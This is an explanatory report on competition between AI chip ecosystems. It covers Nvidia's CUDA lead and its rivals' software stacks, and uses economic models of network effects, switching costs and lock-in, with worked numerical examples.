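# Competition between AI chip ecosystems: network effects, market concentration and policy

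## AI chips, the software around them, and who sells them

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which involves multiplying the entries of two large tables of numbers and adding up the results, repeated many billions of times. Companies that train or run AI models buy accelerators by the thousand or rent them from cloud providers. Most accelerators on sale come from Nvidia, an American company.

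An AI chip is of little use without software that turns a researcher's program into instructions for the chip, tools for finding out why the program runs slowly, and staff who can use both. The chip, its software and tools, the developers who know it and the products that work with it make up an ecosystem, and chip makers compete largely through their ecosystems. Nvidia's is built on a proprietary programming platform called CUDA. AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei have their own ecosystems. Competition authorities are interested in the market because Nvidia is so far ahead. Governments also regard the chips as strategic goods, whose supply or control brings a state gains or risks that private buyers and sellers do not take into account.

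### Kinds of chip

An ordinary computer's central processor works through its tasks largely one after another, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, works on thousands of numbers at once. Chip makers developed GPUs for video games, which repeat the same small calculation for every point on the screen. GPUs also turned out to suit matrix multiplication very well, because each entry of the result can be calculated independently of the others.

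*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern Nvidia GPU as a collection of "streaming multiprocessors", each with many small cores that run the same instruction on different data. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, which handle whole blocks of a matrix. The first version multiplied two 4×4 matrices per tick. The product has 16 entries and each takes 4 multiply-and-add steps, so a tensor core did 64 steps in the time an ordinary core did one. Later versions handle larger blocks and can also use less precise numbers, which are quicker to multiply.

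Other companies make AI chips that are not based on graphics processors. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for one job, in this case AI. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) reports that Google's engineers tried the 5,000 most downloaded models on the public site Hugging Face, including language, speech and image models, and found that they ran on the TPU. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD, describes such chips as typically hard-wired to suit a specific AI algorithm, which is an overstatement at least for the TPU. Giving up most other work, such as graphics and the very precise arithmetic that physicists want, can let an AI-only chip do more AI work per dollar or per watt.

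The distinction is also eroding from the other side. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that high-precision arithmetic became a lower priority in Nvidia's own data-centre GPUs, while the performance of the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI doubled every 1.43 years. (A further type, the field-programmable gate array, lets customers reconfigure the chip after manufacture. It plays little part in this competition.)

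### Training, inference and the network between chips

Developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing a vast dataset and repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters, which takes enormous computing power in one place for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, and it must serve very many users quickly and at low cost.

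Inference has two stages that strain different parts of a chip. In "prefill", the chip reads the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In "decode", it produces the answer piece by piece and must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each piece, so memory speed tends to limit how fast it runs. Huawei has designed separate chips for the two stages. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, its chairman, Xu (2025), presented the Ascend 950PR, which has cheaper memory, for prefill, and the Ascend 950DT, which has faster memory, for decode and training.

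Specialisation of this sort should leave openings for newcomers, and Jackson and Hogg report that some commentators expect the growth of inference to shift demand towards ASICs. But specialisation had not obviously hurt Nvidia by mid-2026. In June, Chen (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that the company's dominance was extending from training into inference.

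A large model does not fit on one chip, and would take far too long to train there even if it did, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. These chips have to exchange results before each new step can begin, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. To speed up this exchange, Nvidia has its own link between GPUs, called NVLink, and chip makers write communication libraries, the software that moves data from chip to chip.

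Huawei also uses the network between chips to compensate for weaker manufacturing. Xu expected mainland China to lag in chip production technology for a relatively long time. His answer was a "SuperPoD", due in late 2026, that would link up to 8,192 Ascend chips fast enough for them to work like a single computer. A message between cabinets would take 2.1 microseconds, down from about 3 with existing technology.

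### The sellers

Nvidia designs GPUs and pays other companies to manufacture them. Its most advanced data-centre products are the Blackwell and Rubin generations. These are merchant chips, which any buyer can purchase if export rules allow it. Koh reported in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (2026) that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime chief executive and most visible advocate, had resigned by mid-November 2026.

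AMD, the second-largest maker of GPUs, sells the Instinct line to data centres. Its data-centre revenue, which includes ordinary server processors, more than doubled to $6.7 billion in one quarter, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu in *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026). Intel also sells accelerators, with limited success.

Google and Amazon began with in-house chips, which a cloud or AI company designs for its own data centres. Both now also sell them to outsiders and remain among Nvidia's main customers. Microsoft and Meta have also designed their own chips. Broadcom and Marvell do much of the engineering for such projects, supplying custom chip designs and components. Broadcom is also developing a chip with OpenAI.

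Huawei, which the research organisation Epoch AI describes as China's leading AI chip designer, makes the Ascend series. Cambricon is a smaller Chinese supplier. Both sell mainly within China, where American export controls restrict Nvidia's sales. Among start-ups, Jon Peddie Research counted about 150 companies working on more than 200 designs, many of them for inference, according to Huxiu.

Nearly everyone on this list depends on the same manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC. According to Jackson and Hogg, TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. Even a rival with an excellent design has to compete with Nvidia for TSMC's production capacity.

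### From a line of PyTorch to the silicon

Developers rarely write code for a chip directly. They write in a framework, usually PyTorch, which began at Meta, or JAX, which is Google's. Both are open source. In the line `z = x.mm(y)`, for example, x and y are tensors (tables of numbers) and `mm` stands for matrix multiplication. Nothing in the line specifies a chip.

PyTorch first converts the Python line into C++, a faster language, and does a lot of bookkeeping. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) traces a different operation along the same path and finds that it can pass through more than 20 intermediate function calls before any arithmetic happens. The dispatcher is the most important step for competition. *How Does the Dispatcher Work?* (Orenstein, 2026) explains that every tensor carries a set of tags, one of which identifies the device that holds it. The dispatcher looks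 up the operation and the tag in a table to find the function to call. If x and y are on an Nvidia GPU, the tag is "cuda" and the call goes to the CUDA backend, the part of PyTorch that turns operations into work for Nvidia's chips. Another company can add its own chip to the table without PyTorch's maintainers rewriting anything. Amazon and Huawei do this through a slot that PyTorch reserves for outside devices.

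On Nvidia hardware, the backend then calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines. cuBLAS contains many kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, and picks the one that best suits the size of the matrices (Mochi Lab, *From Assembly to PyTorch*). The CUDA runtime launches the kernel, the driver passes the commands to the GPU, and the tensor cores do the multiplying. Nvidia's engineers wrote the library's kernels and usually compiled them before shipping it. A developer who needs an operation that no library covers can write a kernel in CUDA's version of C++ and compile it with Nvidia's compiler, NVCC. Running a whole model involves a very long series of these steps. *PyTorch model(x) to GPU* (Carmody, 2025) describes how one call to a model breaks up into tensor operations, then into library calls or kernel launches, and finally into hardware commands.

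AMD's software stack, ROCm, has the same structure as Nvidia's. Its matrix libraries, rocBLAS and hipBLASLt, correspond to cuBLAS, and its language, HIP, corresponds to CUDA's. AMD's *What is ROCm?* (2025) also lists a tool that translates CUDA source code into HIP.

Google and Amazon rely much more on the compiler. Google's XLA compiler turns operations into TPU programs. On Trainium, according to *What is TorchNeuron?* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the backend by default compiles each operation into its own small executable the first time the operation runs on a given matrix size, then stores the result for reuse. Compiling spares the chipmaker from writing a kernel by hand for every case, but it takes time. Simpson concedes that Google's earlier attempt to run PyTorch on TPUs suffered from severe delays while programs compiled. When Trainium has no version of an operation, the operation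 runs on the ordinary processor with a warning, so the developer gets the right answer, but slowly. Both companies also provide languages for writing kernels by hand when the compiler does a poor job.

Huawei presents its stack, CANN, as a full set of layers, from an adapter for frameworks down through operator libraries, a kernel language and a compiler to the driver. The sample program in *TorchNPU*, Huawei's PyTorch plug-in, contains the line above, `z = x.mm(y)`, after a short command that places x and y on an Ascend chip.

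| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Google | Amazon | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch backend | CUDA backend (open) | ROCm version of PyTorch (open) | TorchTPU (open) | TorchNeuron (open, beta) | TorchNPU (open) |
| Libraries of kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN (proprietary) | rocBLAS, hipBLASLt, MIOpen (open) | XLA generates most kernels | Neuron Kernel Library (open) | CANN operator library (open) |
| Language for new kernels | CUDA C++ | HIP | Pallas, Helion | NKI | Ascend C |
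| Compiler | NVCC (proprietary) | ROCm compilers (open) | XLA (open, except TPU-specific parts) | Neuron Compiler (not listed as open); NKI Compiler (open) | BiSheng (open interfaces only) |
| Runtime and driver | CUDA runtime and Driver API (proprietary) | HIP, ROCr, amdgpu (open) | libtpu (proprietary) | Neuron Runtime (not listed as open); kernel driver (open) | CANN runtime (open); Ascend driver |
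| Chip | Blackwell, Rubin | Instinct | TPU | Trainium | Ascend |

All five bridges to PyTorch are open source. Beneath them, Nvidia's stack is mostly closed, while its rivals publish much more of theirs. Near the bottom of the stack, for example, AMD's runtime ROCr implements an open standard, while the closest thing in CUDA is a proprietary interface, according to the cloud provider DigitalOcean. But the rivals' openness has gaps. AWS lists the parts of its Neuron software that are open and promises more, but the list doesn't include the main compiler or the runtime. Xu promised to open-source CANN by the end of 2025, but to open only the interfaces of the compiler and the virtual instruction set. GMT8 Press' news flash *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026) reported in February that the company had finished.

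Huawei has commercial reasons to open its code. A company with few outside developers has a lot to gain from letting them inspect and repair its code, and Xu said openly that Huawei means to make its AI money from hardware. Tom's Hardware, in *Huawei is making its Ascend AI GPU software toolkit open-source*, described the plan as a way to compete better with CUDA. Open code can also be worse than closed code. In August 2026, AMD announced in *ROCm 10.0* that the release's largest single investment had gone to communication libraries, to close gaps with Nvidia's equivalents.

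### Some terms from economics

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect is direct when the benefit comes from the other users themselves. For example, so many people work with CUDA that an engineer who hits an obscure CUDA error can probably find somebody who has already solved it.

An indirect network effect works through complements, products that raise the value of another product. A library of fast kernels for Nvidia's GPUs is one example. As more of these GPUs come into use, programmers have more reason to write such libraries, which make the GPUs more attractive to the next buyer. IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society, quotes Xu making the same point about Huawei's software, that wide use creates an ecosystem and that with less use "the ecosystem will disappear". Some complements don't favour any one company. PyTorch, for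 example, raises the value of all five companies' chips, and as their backends improve, the choice of chip matters less to developers.

Switching cost is the money, time and performance a user loses by moving from one ecosystem to another. Koh gives the standard example of a firm that has built its products on CUDA and finds its whole codebase tied to Nvidia, even if a rival's chip is cheaper or faster. Simpson writes that moving a PyTorch model to a TPU should take no more than changing "cuda" to "tpu", but that this change alone will not get peak speed, since the model's design may favour GPUs.

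A buyer who uses two or more rival ecosystems at once is multi-homing. Google does this on a very large scale, installing TPUs in its data centres while still buying from Nvidia.

Tipping is the movement of a market towards a single supplier because each adoption makes the next more likely. Jackson and Hogg describe what look like two halves of such a feedback loop. They attribute CUDA's position as the industry standard to Nvidia's strength in the market, and AMD's trouble in catching up partly to CUDA. They also credit Nvidia's early start and the performance of its chips, so their account does not establish that the loop alone produced Nvidia's lead.

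### The puzzle

Nvidia is far ahead in AI chips, though estimates of its share vary. Koh cites industry estimates that gave it around 80% of the market for high-end data-centre chips in November 2026. Huxiu had put Nvidia's share of accelerators near 90% in August. Its share of computing power is lower, at about three-fifths in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) and over 60% in Epoch AI's data, which include the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

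Yet there are real alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its TPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who compared the best GPUs of each year, find that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's performance advantage, though not by enough to cause a major shift in the market. Nvidia also leads despite charging high prices. Huxiu puts the price of a top accelerator at about $30,000 and the company's margin at 75%, some 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. With margins that high, rivals would normally undercut the leader and customers would leave.

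Nvidia may keep so many customers because it still sells the best chip. Or it may have secured so much of TSMC's capacity that rivals cannot deliver in volume, in which case its share should fall once they can. Buyers may also depend on the software and developers around Nvidia's chips, and then a rival with equally good hardware, lower prices and ample supply could still struggle to win them over.

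## How network effects can lock in a market: the models and a worked example

In the 1980s, economists thinking of telephones, video recorders and mainframe computers worked out how buyers' dependence on one another, and on their own past choices, can keep out a better or cheaper rival. In some of their models, a buyer stays with the leader because of what it has already spent, and in others because it expects everyone else to stay. A rival can solve the first problem by offering one customer a large enough discount, but the second requires many customers to switch at about the same time.

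### Expectations that fulfil themselves

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, start with a buyer who will pay up to r + v(y) for a product. Here r is the value of the product on its own, which differs from buyer to buyer, and v(y) is the extra value of a network with y users. Each additional user increases v(y), but by less than the one before.

Buyers must choose before they know how large each network will be, so they rely on expectations. Each firm then decides how much to sell, taking those expectations and the other firms' sales as given. Katz and Shapiro count an outcome as an equilibrium only if the expectations turn out to be correct.

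If all products are compatible, y covers the customers of every firm, and there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the firms share the market equally. If they are incompatible, each firm has only its own customers as a network, and the same costs and tastes can support several equilibria. For example, take two identical firms, let the keenest buyer value the product alone at 1 (net of its production cost), and let v(y) = 3y/(1 + y). These numbers are invented, but the model then gives the following results:

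| | Total sales | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Buyers' gain over the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, buyers expect firm 1 to win | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.87 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Incompatible, buyers expect an even split | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| Compatible | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

In the first row, firm 2's product is as good as firm 1's and costs the same to make. But buyers expect it to have no users, and without users it would sell for less than its production cost, so firm 2 stays out and the buyers' expectation proves correct. Katz and Shapiro suggest that a reputation for leading markets may explain IBM's rapid rise in personal computers.

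Network effects don't always let one firm take the whole market. Katz and Shapiro prove that this can happen only if v(A) is at least A, where A is the value the keenest buyer places on the product alone. In the example, A is 1 and v(1) is 1.5, so the condition holds. If the network effect were a third as strong, v(1) would be 0.5 and the outcome in the first row would no longer be possible. For AI chips, it therefore matters how much of an accelerator's value comes from other people using it and how much comes from the chip itself.

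The model covers a single period. It does not include an installed base or show how a market moves from one equilibrium to another, and Katz and Shapiro themselves call for models that do.

### Why a leader may refuse compatibility

In the example, compatibility raises each firm's profit from 0.59 to 1 when the two are evenly matched, but lowers a dominant firm's profit from 1.87 to 1. Katz and Shapiro find more generally that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when society would gain from it. Small firms tend to want it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

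Whether the dominant firm can block compatibility depends on how it is achieved. A common standard needs every firm's consent, so the dominant firm can veto it, but a single firm can build an adapter. An adapter would raise Firm 2's earnings from 0 to 1, so it would build one at any cost below 1. A translation layer that lets CUDA programs run on another company's chip is an example of an adapter. Katz and Shapiro add that strict enforcement of patent and copyright law can prevent a rival from building an adapter without the leader's agreement.

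Even if the firms can bargain, they may reject compatibility that would be worth its cost overall. Compatibility raises their combined profit from 1.87 to 2, so together they would pay at most 0.13 for it, while the total gain including buyers is 1.20. A small firm may also build an adapter that costs more than its total benefit, because part of the firm's gain is business taken from the large one. Katz and Shapiro also concede that a firm has less reason to invest in building a network if it expects to share it with rivals.

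In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) reviewed two decades of this research and concluded that firms probably choose incompatibility too often. Compatibility makes rivals compete harder on price and removes the advantage of a large installed base. Farrell and Klemperer acknowledged that incompatible firms sometimes compete so hard for early customers that buyers do just as well as they would with compatible products.

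IBM faced the choice with its System/360 computers, launched in 1964. Saloner (1988), in *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization*, describes how IBM made the whole range run the same software, from the smallest model to one almost a thousand times as powerful. Customers could upgrade without rewriting their programs, and the range was an enormous success. But the stable interfaces also helped competitors build compatible products. By the late 1960s other companies sold disk and tape drives that plugged into IBM's machines, and in 1975 Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer, delivered a cheaper computer that ran IBM software. Nvidia has a similar problem with CUDA. Customers want their programs to keep working on each new GPU, but a stable interface is easier for a translation layer to imitate.

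### Software and switching costs

Indirect network effects through software depend on the fixed cost of writing it. As Saloner explains, a larger installed base spreads that cost over more users. Suppose a library of kernels costs $2 million to write. To pay for itself, it must be worth at least $500 per chip if 4,000 chips are in use, but only $20 per chip if 100,000 are. The more popular chip therefore gets libraries for rare operations that nobody would write for the other. Developers write the most useful libraries first, which is one reason to expect later users to add less value, as Katz and Shapiro assume.

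Switching costs work differently, because they arise from a buyer's own earlier investments. Saloner lists the software a firm has written for its machines, the information systems it has adapted to them and the staff it has trained. Together these can tie the customer to a vendor far more tightly than the price of the hardware would suggest. Farrell and Klemperer cite Greenstein's study of American federal agencies' mainframe purchases in the 1970s, which found that agencies tended to buy again from their existing vendor, even after controlling for other reasons the vendor might have suited them. This is evidence from the computer industry, but it does not measure how customers' fear of being tied to a vendor affects their first purchase.

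In the simplest theory, that fear protects them. Suppose a computing cluster costs $10 million to supply, and the customer will later want an extension that costs $4 million to supply and is worth $9 million to it. Once the customer can no longer switch, the vendor will charge $9 million for the extension and make a $5 million profit on it. Competing vendors foresee this profit and cut the price of the original cluster to $5 million. The customer pays $14 million in total, which equals the cost of supplying both the cluster and the extension.

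Saloner shows how easily this breaks down when there is a second customer for whom the extension is worth only $6 million. If the vendor can't tell the two customers apart, selling to both at $6 million earns it $4 million, while selling to one at $9 million earns $5 million. The vendor therefore charges $9 million, and the second customer goes without, even though the extension is worth more to that customer than it costs to make. Vendors also compete less intensely for "new" business than the theory assumes. A firm buying machines for a new purpose may later want to connect them to its old ones, and its current vendor usually hears about the plan first.

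Switching costs can help some newcomers. According to Farrell and Klemperer, a leader that has to charge everyone the same price may prefer to keep high margins on its existing customers rather than cut prices to win new ones. This leaves room for a small entrant that sells only to uncommitted buyers. Entry is much harder for a firm that needs the leader's existing customers, perhaps to reach an efficient size.

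### Early leads and inertia

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how a market can end up with one technology by accident. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Half the buyers naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other.

Suppose each buyer values their favourite of two technologies at 10 more than the other, and each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. Each buyer is equally likely to prefer either technology. At first everyone picks their favourite, so the lead moves up or down by one with each purchase. Once one technology is 11 adopters ahead, every later buyer chooses it, including those who prefer the other. Reaching that lead takes 121 buyers on average, and either technology is equally likely to win. According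 to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, Arthur proved that the market eventually reaches such a point. He also found that the winner need not be the better technology, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily dislodge it.

Two of Arthur's assumptions matter a lot for AI chips. His buyers care only about past adoptions, which Farrell and Klemperer think suits technologies that improve with practice better than most network goods. A chip buyer also cares whether people will still be writing software for the chip in three years. That could strengthen an early lead, if everyone expects the leader to stay ahead, or weaken it, if everyone expects the newcomer to win. Arthur's technologies also have no owner who can cut prices. Nvidia, Google and Huawei can all sell cheaply to early customers and hope to earn the money back later. (Economists are still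 arguing about how often bad technologies really have won in this way.)

Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model covers buyers who do look ahead. As Farrell and Klemperer describe it, buyers choose in sequence and know one another's preferences. If everyone would be better off with the new product, the first buyer can adopt it knowing that the second will then want to follow, and so will the third, so buyers don't get stuck with the old product. Farrell and Klemperer find the argument fairly convincing for two groups of buyers but much less so for many, because with many the first buyer has to trust a long chain of other people's reasoning.

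*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) models a market in which users can only move to a new product gradually. Those who move first have few others to share software with until the rest arrive, so they lose more than those who move later. The result can be excess inertia, in which users stay with the old product although a move would make them better off overall. The reverse, excess momentum, is also possible: new users may rush to a new product without considering the harm to existing users who can't easily move and are left stranded on the old one.

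Farrell and Klemperer use Farrell and Saloner's animal analogies to describe two versions of the inertia problem. Horses tied to one another stay where they are because none can wander off alone, even if all would like better grass. Penguins on the edge of the ice all want fish, but the first one in is the most likely to meet a predator. The horses need a way to agree on a direction, and the first penguin needs compensation for the risk.

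### A worked example

A few inequalities can describe the same forces. Suppose every user has chip A, and chip B has a net advantage of d in quality and price. Each user gets a network benefit of b times the share of all users on the same chip. Switching from A to B costs s. The values d, b and s are all in the same unit, such as value per chip per year, with the switching cost spread over the years of use.

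A user who stays on A with everyone else gets b. A user who moves alone gets d − s, since almost nobody is there to share software with, and so moves only if d > b + s. If everyone moves together, they keep the network benefit and each gets d + b − s, so all of them gain if d > s. When d is between s and b + s, users stay on A even though they would all like the whole market to move, because none of them gains by moving alone.

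A large buyer brings part of the network with it when it moves. If it accounts for a share k of the market, it gets d + bk − s by moving, so it moves if d > b(1 − k) + s. After that, a lone user who moves joins a share k of the market and leaves behind a share 1 − k, so it also moves if d > b(1 − 2k) + s.

Let d = 0.6, s = 0.3 and k = 0.3. The table shows how large d has to be for each move, first with a strong network benefit and then with a benefit half as strong.

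| Move | Condition | b = 0.8 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone user goes first | d > b + s | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| The large buyer goes first | d > b(1 − k) + s | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| A lone user follows the large buyer | d > b(1 − 2k) + s | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Everyone goes together | d > s | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With b = 0.8, there is excess inertia, because nobody moves even though B's advantage is twice the switching cost and everyone would gain 0.3 if they all moved together.

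Now suppose the chips, prices and switching costs stay the same, but half of the network benefit comes to depend on software that runs equally well on both chips, such as a framework with a good backend for each. Users keep that half whichever chip they choose, so it drops out of the comparison and b falls to 0.4. A lone user still stays, because 0.6 is less than 0.70. But the large buyer moves, because 0.6 exceeds its new threshold of 0.58, and then everyone else follows.

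The example also gives a critical mass. A lone user will join B once B's share of the market exceeds ½[1 − (d − s)/b], which is about 31% when b is 0.8 and 12.5% when b is 0.4. A buyer that considers only its own move will go first only if it is exactly twice that size, with 62.5% or 25% of the market. A buyer between the two sizes could bring the whole market with it, but will move only if it trusts the others to follow. When b is 0.8, our buyer's 30% is just below the critical mass, so its move would not be enough to bring the others with it.

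If the large buyer considers only its own move, it prefers B by just 0.02 at b = 0.4, so A's seller can keep it with a discount slightly bigger than that. Everyone else then stays with A at full price. If the buyer is confident that the others will follow, it expects to gain 0.3 from switching, and the discount has to be much larger. Farrell and Saloner found that a temporary price cut of this kind can keep a rival out permanently. Large, pivotal buyers are therefore likely to get the best deals, and a low price for them isn't proof of healthy competition for the rest.

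B's seller could respond by promising users a refund if too few others switch. At b = 0.8, a lone mover is worse off by 0.5, so the refund could be slightly more than 0.5 for a user who switches alone and shrink as more users switch. Each user then gains by accepting, whatever the others do. The seller owes nothing if everyone accepts, but loses a lot of money if many refuse. Farrell and Klemperer regard such contracts as promising in theory but note that sellers have rarely used them.

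Announcements can also matter, because users choose partly on what they expect. Farrell and Saloner found that announcing a product early can decide whether it succeeds, since some buyers will wait for it instead of joining the old network. According to Farrell and Klemperer, opening a platform to others also influences expectations, because it reassures early users that the owner can't exploit them later. Huawei's decision to open most of its software could have this effect.

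### Where AI chips break the assumptions

Most of these models assume many small buyers who each use one product and can buy as much as they like. The AI chip market differs in several ways, most of which make lock-in weaker than a simple reading of the theory would suggest.

**Few and very large buyers.** A handful of cloud and AI companies buy a large part of the world's accelerators. Farrell and Klemperer argue that markets with such buyers are less likely to get stuck, because one large buyer's decision changes everyone else's incentives. Suppose two buyers each have 30% of the market in the earlier hard case of b = 0.8. If the first moves to B alone, its payoff drops from 0.80 to 0.54. But the second buyer now needs a d of only 0.38 to follow, so it does, and the first buyer's payoff recovers to 0.78. With 60% of the market on B, everyone else follows, and the payoff rises to 1.10. Two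 such buyers can therefore tip a market that one could not, provided the first accepts a lower payoff for a while. Whether it will depends heavily on how long the second takes to follow, and the second may choose to wait because the delay hurts a competitor.

**A fixed porting cost.** The example has the same switching cost for each chip. In practice much of the work of moving a model to another chip, such as rewriting kernels and retraining engineers, has to happen once, however many chips the buyer then installs. If porting cost $30 million, a company with 1,000 chips would pay $30,000 for each, about the price of a top accelerator. With 100,000 chips it would pay $300. (These are invented figures. Measured costs come later.)

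Suppose the large buyer's switching cost is therefore 0.03 per chip, while everyone else's is still 0.3. At b = 0.8, the large buyer's threshold falls from 0.86 to 0.59, so it moves to B. The others' threshold is still 0.62, so they stay on A. The market splits instead of tipping, with 30% on B and the rest on A. Compared with either extreme outcome, this looks more like a market in which Google runs its own chips and smaller companies buy Nvidia's. The split isn't necessarily good, though. The large buyer gains only 0.01 per chip, while each user left on A loses 0.24 because A's network has shrunk.

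A very large buyer may also care less about the network, since it can employ its own engineers to write the software that smaller companies get from others. In the model, that buyer alone has a lower b, which makes it even more likely to move early.

A company can use another chip without abandoning Nvidia, which is called **multi-homing**. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways to achieve compatibility: formal standards, following a leader, leaving adopters to choose for themselves, and using converters or multi-homing. A buyer that multi-homes can keep its older programs on A and put only new work on B, so it gives up less of the network benefit than if it switched entirely.

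The market also becomes harder to hold when users can run their software on both chips. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish the cost of learning to use a new supplier's product from costs that recur with every change of supplier. The cost of porting is mostly a learning cost, so once a company's models run on both chips, s is close to zero for its next order and a lone user's threshold falls to b. At b = 0.4, even a small buyer would then choose B. Software writers can multi-home too, by supporting several chips in the same library, which lowers b for everyone. Exclusive deals are a particular concern in network markets because they can stop buyers from using a second supplier or software writers from supporting one.

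**Rationed supply.** In the models, buyers can get as many chips as they want at the going price. When A is in short supply, some buyers must choose between B and nothing, so A's network benefit doesn't affect their choice. Suppose A's maker can serve only 85% of the market and the other 15% take B. At b = 0.4, B's share is above the critical mass of 12.5%, so users who could have stayed on A now prefer B. At b = 0.8, B's share is well below the critical mass of 31%, so the users on A stay there. But the users on B have no reason to switch back individually when the shortage ends, because each gets 0.72 on B and would get at most 0.68 on A, even if moving were free. A temporary shortage can therefore leave a lasting split. A government that withholds A from some buyers creates the same kind of shortage for them.

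But B can also be short of chips. If it can supply only 10% of the market, it won't reach either critical mass, however much users would like to move. Since nearly all the chip designers depend on TSMC, a shortage of its capacity can hold back both the leader and its rivals. The leader's share may then stay high for years without being good evidence of lock-in.

**Rapid growth.** A new user has no old programs to move and has to learn something whichever chip it chooses, so s roughly cancels out. It picks B if d > b(1 − 2x), where x is B's share. At b = 0.4, new users choose B from the start. Once they number about a seventh of the existing users, B's share reaches 12.5% and existing users begin to switch too. At b = 0.8, new users choose A, so growth only makes A larger. Fast growth helps a rival that already attracts newcomers, but many newcomers to AI will have learned on Nvidia's chips.

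**The shape of the network benefit.** The example assumes that every extra percentage point of market share is worth the same. Katz and Shapiro assume diminishing returns, which seems more realistic for chips because the hundredth programmer to work on a matrix library probably improves it much less than the first. In that case, a rival mainly needs enough users to pay for good software, and in a very large market a 10% share might be plenty. If so, several ecosystems could survive side by side, each with most of the software its users need. But if users depend on many rarely used libraries and on finding engineers with the right experience, the leader's extra size will stay valuable for much longer.

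## The view that Nvidia's software ecosystem reinforces its own lead

Many people who have studied Nvidia think each chip it sells makes the next one easier to sell. Michael Cusumano, an MIT professor who studies platform businesses, described the process in a column for Communications of the ACM around the end of 2023. As Nvidia's GPUs spread through data centres, more developers write applications with CUDA. CUDA programs run only on Nvidia's GPUs, except through emulators that slow them down, so demand for the applications increases demand for the GPUs. Cusumano compares this to the personal computer, where Intel's processors and Microsoft's operating systems increased demand for each other. In Nvidia's case, one company owns both the hardware and the software.

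Competition officials take a similar view. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2025), consulted the industry in early 2024. One respondent said that CUDA was predominant in training language models, that AMD's ROCm was used very little, and that chips and their software form ecosystems whose maturity and community size favour inertia. The Autorité itself concluded that Nvidia appeared to be dominant in the components needed for training, and reported concern about the sector's dependence on CUDA. According to Jackson and Hogg, the European Commission has described the need for a well-developed software stack as one of the high barriers to entering the market for data-centre GPUs.

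Nvidia's critics state this view more strongly. In *Examining the Source of Nvidia's Power in the AI Industry*, Kirkwood (2025) calls CUDA the moat around Nvidia's castle. SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, also describes a "software moat". The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024) told the European Commission that Nvidia had built a closed environment around its GPUs.

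Lattner (2025) makes the strongest version of this argument in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 3*. He argues that Nvidia's installed base ensures that most AI research happens in CUDA, which draws more investment into Nvidia's platform, while rivals are always chasing the latest advance on Nvidia's hardware. Lattner co-founded Modular, which sells an alternative to CUDA, so he has a commercial interest in making dependence on Nvidia look like a problem. Nvidia (2026) has the opposite interest but makes a similar claim in its annual report, telling shareholders that customers' confidence in building on its platform was "one of the deepest moats we have created". This agreement is some evidence that the mechanism exists, but weaker evidence of its strength, because investors like a lasting advantage, and critics and rivals have their own reasons to make Nvidia's lead look secure.

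### From gaming cards to AI

Nvidia learned early that backing a losing standard can threaten a company's survival. Kirkwood recounts that Nvidia's first chip, in 1995, came with the company's own way of programming graphics. Microsoft then built a different standard, Direct3D, into PCs, and game developers used that instead. Nvidia nearly went bankrupt before it adopted Microsoft's standard.

In the early 2000s some scientists began using GPUs for calculations unrelated to graphics, including neural networks, but they had to write them as graphics operations, with numbers stored as the colours of an image. CUDA, which Nvidia announced in 2006 and released in 2007, removed that requirement. Programmers could write in an extended version of C, a language many of them already knew, and the development kit was free.

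Nvidia also put CUDA into its ordinary GeForce gaming cards. In a March 2026 speech, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, recalled that this had consumed the vast majority of the company's profits at a time when it couldn't afford it (Nvidia, *Transcript*, 2026). Many new platforms fail because developers don't want to write for hardware that nobody owns, and nobody wants hardware without software. CUDA avoided this problem because gamers were buying GeForce cards anyway, so millions of machines could run it before much CUDA software existed. A student could learn on a home PC and later run the same code on an expensive server. Lattner notes that keeping to one compatible product line meant accepting some chips that were less efficient than specialised ones would have been.

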